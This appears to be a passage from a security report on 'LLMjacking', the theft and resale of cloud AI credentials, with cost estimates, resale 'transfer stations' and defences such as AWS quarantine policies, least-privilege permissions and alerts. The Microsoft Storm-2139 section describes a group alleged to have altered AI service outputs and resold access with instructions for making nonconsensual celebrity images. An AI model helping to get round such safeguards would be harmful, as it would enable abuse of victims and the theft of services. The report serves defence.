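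The other prompts were more varied. One person wanted help with a puzzle, and another asked for a script to collect Claude's answers in bulk. A student at a Russian university used Claude for a project on a chatbot that tells students their timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig calls the student an attacker but thinks the prompts went through a bot hosted outside Russia. If someone else ran that bot, the student may not have known that the access was stolen.

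Like Permiso's test, these logs don't cover attackers who avoid accounts with invocation logging. Sysdig also reports a tenfold increase in requests during July, but nearly nine in ten of the requests it recorded came in the two bursts, so one or two busy services could account for the increase.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over a more harmful use of stolen access. It accused them of abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft said it had identified four of the defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls the group Storm-2139.

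Microsoft alleges that members collected customers' credentials from public sources, as the people who tried Entro's keys did. They then changed what the AI services would produce and resold the access with instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and the buyers made the images. These are one side's allegations in a civil case, although Microsoft could examine its own systems for evidence.

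The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. After the filings became public in January 2025, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The sender may have had a grudge, so the number is only weak evidence of how many customers such a service can have. Microsoft took the infighting as a sign that the lawsuit was a strong deterrent. The lawsuit may have deterred this group, but other sellers were in business in 2026.

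### How sellers reach their customers

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one such business. Cohen and Fogel wrote the report for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Bots scanned the internet for AI servers without passwords. Within two to eight hours, on average, other machines tested what the servers could do. An online marketplace linked to those machines offered access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

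Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, but that total appears to include a separate campaign against a different kind of server. The evidence that one organisation ran both the scanning and the shop is also incomplete, and Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that the sellers may have read public scan results instead.

The decoys were open servers, so the study doesn't show that leaked AWS keys reached the marketplace. But many open servers run only free models, so they can't supply Claude or GPT. A marketplace that really offered models from 30 providers would have needed paid accounts, stolen credentials or servers that pass requests on to paid services.

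In separate cases handled by Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. Such services, known as "transfer stations", often advertise on Chinese-language shopping sites. Customers buy credit anonymously and send their prompts to the station, which chooses a credential and forwards the request.

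According to Unit 42, many of these customers are developers looking for cheaper AI, and others live where providers restrict access. Unit 42 also warns that rival states could use the stations to train their own models, but gives no example. It doesn't say how many customers are in each group, so it's unclear whether developers now outnumber the role-players of 2024. Buyers also risk a station sending their prompts to a worse model than the one they paid for, or searching their conversations for confidential data.

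Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the same trade from the victims' side, drawing on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), Google sees a division of labour between the criminals who break in and those who run the resale services, which it calls "LLM Mixers". This makes it more plausible that Permiso's key changed hands before its heavy use began.

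Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one mixer sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, and that a single victim's bill rose by almost $1 million. At AWS's standard price for Claude Sonnet 5, $60 buys four million output tokens, so a customer who uses more than that in a month costs the victim more than the seller earns. The seller would need nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so it probably earned much less than the victim lost.

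### Where the $46,000 estimate comes from

The cost of more than $46,000 a day that Cabra quotes matches an estimate by Brucato from May 2024. Brucato used AWS's prices for Claude 2, which were $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, and took the average of $0.016. The quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, and Brucato assumed that a thief would use all of it in four AWS regions:

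- 500,000 tokens a minute at $0.016 per thousand cost $8 a minute.
- Over 24 hours, that comes to $11,520.
- In four regions, it comes to $46,080 a day.

Brucato presents this as the worst case. The thief would have to fill the quota every minute of the day in all four regions, with as many output tokens as input tokens. Chat services usually send a model far more text than they get back. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost $27,648.

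The prices are also out of date. At AWS's standard prices for Claude Sonnet 5, Brucato's traffic would cost $25,920 a day. But a thief can choose a more expensive model, and by September 2024 Sysdig had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for users of Claude 3 Opus. The original estimate is therefore the maximum for only one model at one quota.

Google has seen larger bills. Muncaster quotes it as finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. Unit 42 also reports losses of nearly $1 million. At the average of Sonnet 5's input and output prices, $100,000 a day buys about 7.7 million tokens a minute, nearly four times Brucato's rate. Google's cases involved several cloud and AI providers, so they aren't directly comparable with Bedrock's quotas.

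These losses are larger than typical, since companies tend to call in Mandiant or Unit 42 for serious incidents. Truffle Security looked at accounts whose leaked keys still worked in August 2026. Among the 1,059 keys that could read an account's spending, the median for July was three cents, and only nine accounts had spent more than $10,000. This sample probably understates losses, because an owner who gets a huge bill is likely to cancel the key, which removes the account from the sample. Permiso's $3,500 bill lies between these extremes, but it is a single case.

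### Permissions work before the first request

AWS refused every attempt to run a model with Entro's keys, so the thieves' speed didn't help them. A company can get the same protection by giving each key only the permissions its program needs, a practice called least privilege.

Least privilege depends on every developer getting every policy right. A company with many AWS accounts can also set a service control policy, a limit that applies across accounts whatever their own policies allow. One example from AWS blocks every model except an approved family. AWS recommends this over a list of banned models, which would need updating whenever a new model appeared.

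Such a policy is most useful in accounts where nobody uses AI. Sugue says that in several of Google's cases, the victim had never activated the AI services the attackers used. Such limits matter more on Bedrock now that customers no longer have to switch models on.

Permissions can't fully protect a program that needs Claude, because a thief with the program's key can use Claude too. The company can still limit the key to one inexpensive model. Unit 42 also advises allowing access only from the company's own network where possible, which would make the key useless to a transfer station.

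### What AWS's quarantine blocks

If the permissions allow a model to run, the owner's loss depends on how soon someone cuts off the access. At Brucato's maximum of $46,080 a day, the owner loses $32 a minute.

| Access ends after | Charges at $32 a minute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $160 | AWS quickly quarantines a key found on GitHub |
| 1 hour | $1,920 | A one-hour credential expires |
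| 8 hours | $15,360 | The owner wakes up and reads an alert |
| 35 hours | $67,200 | AWS blocks the account, as it did 35 hours into the heavy use of Permiso's key |

In a test summarised in FAUN.dev's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, AWS attached its quarantine policy within minutes of a key appearing on GitHub. Thieves may still try a key before then, but they'd have little time to run up a bill. AWS took more than a month to quarantine Permiso's leaked key.

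AWS extended the policy to Bedrock on 2 October 2024. By Clark's count, the update added about 29 forbidden actions, five of them for Bedrock. In the AWS text, last edited in March 2026, three of the five Bedrock bans stop the user from running models through ordinary, streamed or batch requests. The fourth stops the user from accepting the terms for a new model. The fifth blocks an old method of enabling models, which AWS has since retired.

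Sysdig saw attackers adopt Converse, a newer way of sending prompts, within 30 days of its release. The policy doesn't mention Converse, but AWS says blocking InvokeModel also blocks Converse.

The policy also prevents the user from starting servers, creating new users or keys, and reading or deleting stored files. AWS says it aims to limit fraudulent charges without affecting existing resources, which helps explain why it doesn't switch off the key. Even so, a website that used the key to fetch customers' photographs would stop showing them.

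A quarantined key remains valid for anything the policy doesn't forbid. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (2026) cites an analysis by the cloud economist Corey Quinn, which found that someone holding such a key may still be able to run commands on existing servers, interfere with logs and take on other roles in the account. Those roles have their own permissions, which may include access to models. Quinn based his analysis on the published policy and did not test an attack. The owner still needs to deactivate the key, and the quarantine only gives them more time to do so.

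AWS can also quarantine only the keys it knows have been exposed, and it may never learn of one that a thief copied from a private server. The quarantine policy can't restrict a root user's key, because it attaches only to ordinary users, groups and roles. About one in six of the leaked keys in Truffle Security's collection were root keys.

### Most of the leaked keys still worked

On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked key pairs that had worked when its scanners first found them, and 88% still worked. It could read the creation dates of 2,903 keys, half of which were more than five years old. Truffle tested only pairs it held in full, so the 88% may not apply to every leaked key. Truffle published the results to launch a product for investigating such keys, but the test was simple and the result is too high for a few careless owners to explain.

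Among the working keys, 929 belonged to users whom AWS had already quarantined. The real number is probably higher, because Truffle Security could read the policies of only some users. In 112 cases, AWS had applied a version of the quarantine policy that it stopped using in 2023, so the keys' owners had had about three years to act on its warning.

Temporary credentials expire whether or not the owner notices a warning. They may not stop the first theft, since the thieves in hrbrmstr's study used credentials within ten seconds. But a one-hour credential would have been useless to the chat service that drained Permiso's account 41 days after the first attempts, and it would be hard to resell. Expiry protects less if the thief controls the server that receives the credentials, as in Sysdig's May 2024 case, because the thief can copy each new one.

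### Why an alert doesn't stop the spending

A budget alert notifies the owner when spending passes a chosen amount. It does not block further requests, so a thief can keep going until somebody reads the alert and cuts off access. Truffle Security found an alert on only 262 accounts, 9.5% of those whose budgets it could read, and the median threshold was $8. At $32 a minute, a thief would pass that threshold in 15 seconds.

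Cloud billing figures usually lag behind use by some hours, which delays the warning further. Sugue reports that in one of Google's cases, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. An owner who went to bed before the attack could have missed all of it. The alert would still have been useful the next morning, because it could have kept the abuse from continuing for weeks.

An alert based on activity can come sooner. In an account that has never used AI, the first request to Bedrock is suspicious even if it costs nothing or fails. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of AI services as a critical incident. With Entro's keys, an activity alert could have gone off at the first of hundreds of attempts to run a model. Such an alert would be less useful for a company whose own programs call Claude all day.

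Quotas limit how fast money is lost while the owner is asleep. If Brucato's account had been limited to 50,000 tokens a minute in one region, the worst case would have been $1,152 a day instead of $46,080. But a thief can exhaust a low quota sooner, and a company that raises its quota for a busy day also raises the most a thief can spend.

Cutting off the leaked credential may not be enough, because the owner also has to find any credentials the intruder created. According to Sugue, one attacker in Google's report kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud while watching the billing page to see how much the theft was costing. A key without permission to create accounts would have prevented this.

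### Bedrock API keys

In July 2025 AWS introduced a simpler credential for Bedrock, the Bedrock API key. It is a single string that the program sends with each request, and anyone who has the string can use it. With an ordinary access key, the program sends a signature made with the secret, not the secret itself. The single string is convenient for developers because many AI services work the same way, but a thief also has only one thing to copy.

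The new keys are meant for Bedrock, so a leak can do less damage. A thief who finds one doesn't automatically get the company's files and servers, as might happen with a broad access key. But the thief knows immediately what the key is for, while visitors using Entro's keys had to find out whether the account offered any models.

AWS offers short-term Bedrock keys that last no more than 12 hours and long-term keys that can last much longer. A stolen short-term key could still cost the account owner $23,040 at Brucato's maximum rate, but it would be useless the next day. Unit 42 recommends these short-term keys over long-term access keys. Long-term Bedrock keys, like other old credentials, can stay active because nobody remembers to cancel them.

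AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that stops users throughout an organisation from creating long-term Bedrock keys or using existing ones. A company that doesn't need these keys can adopt the policy before one leaks.
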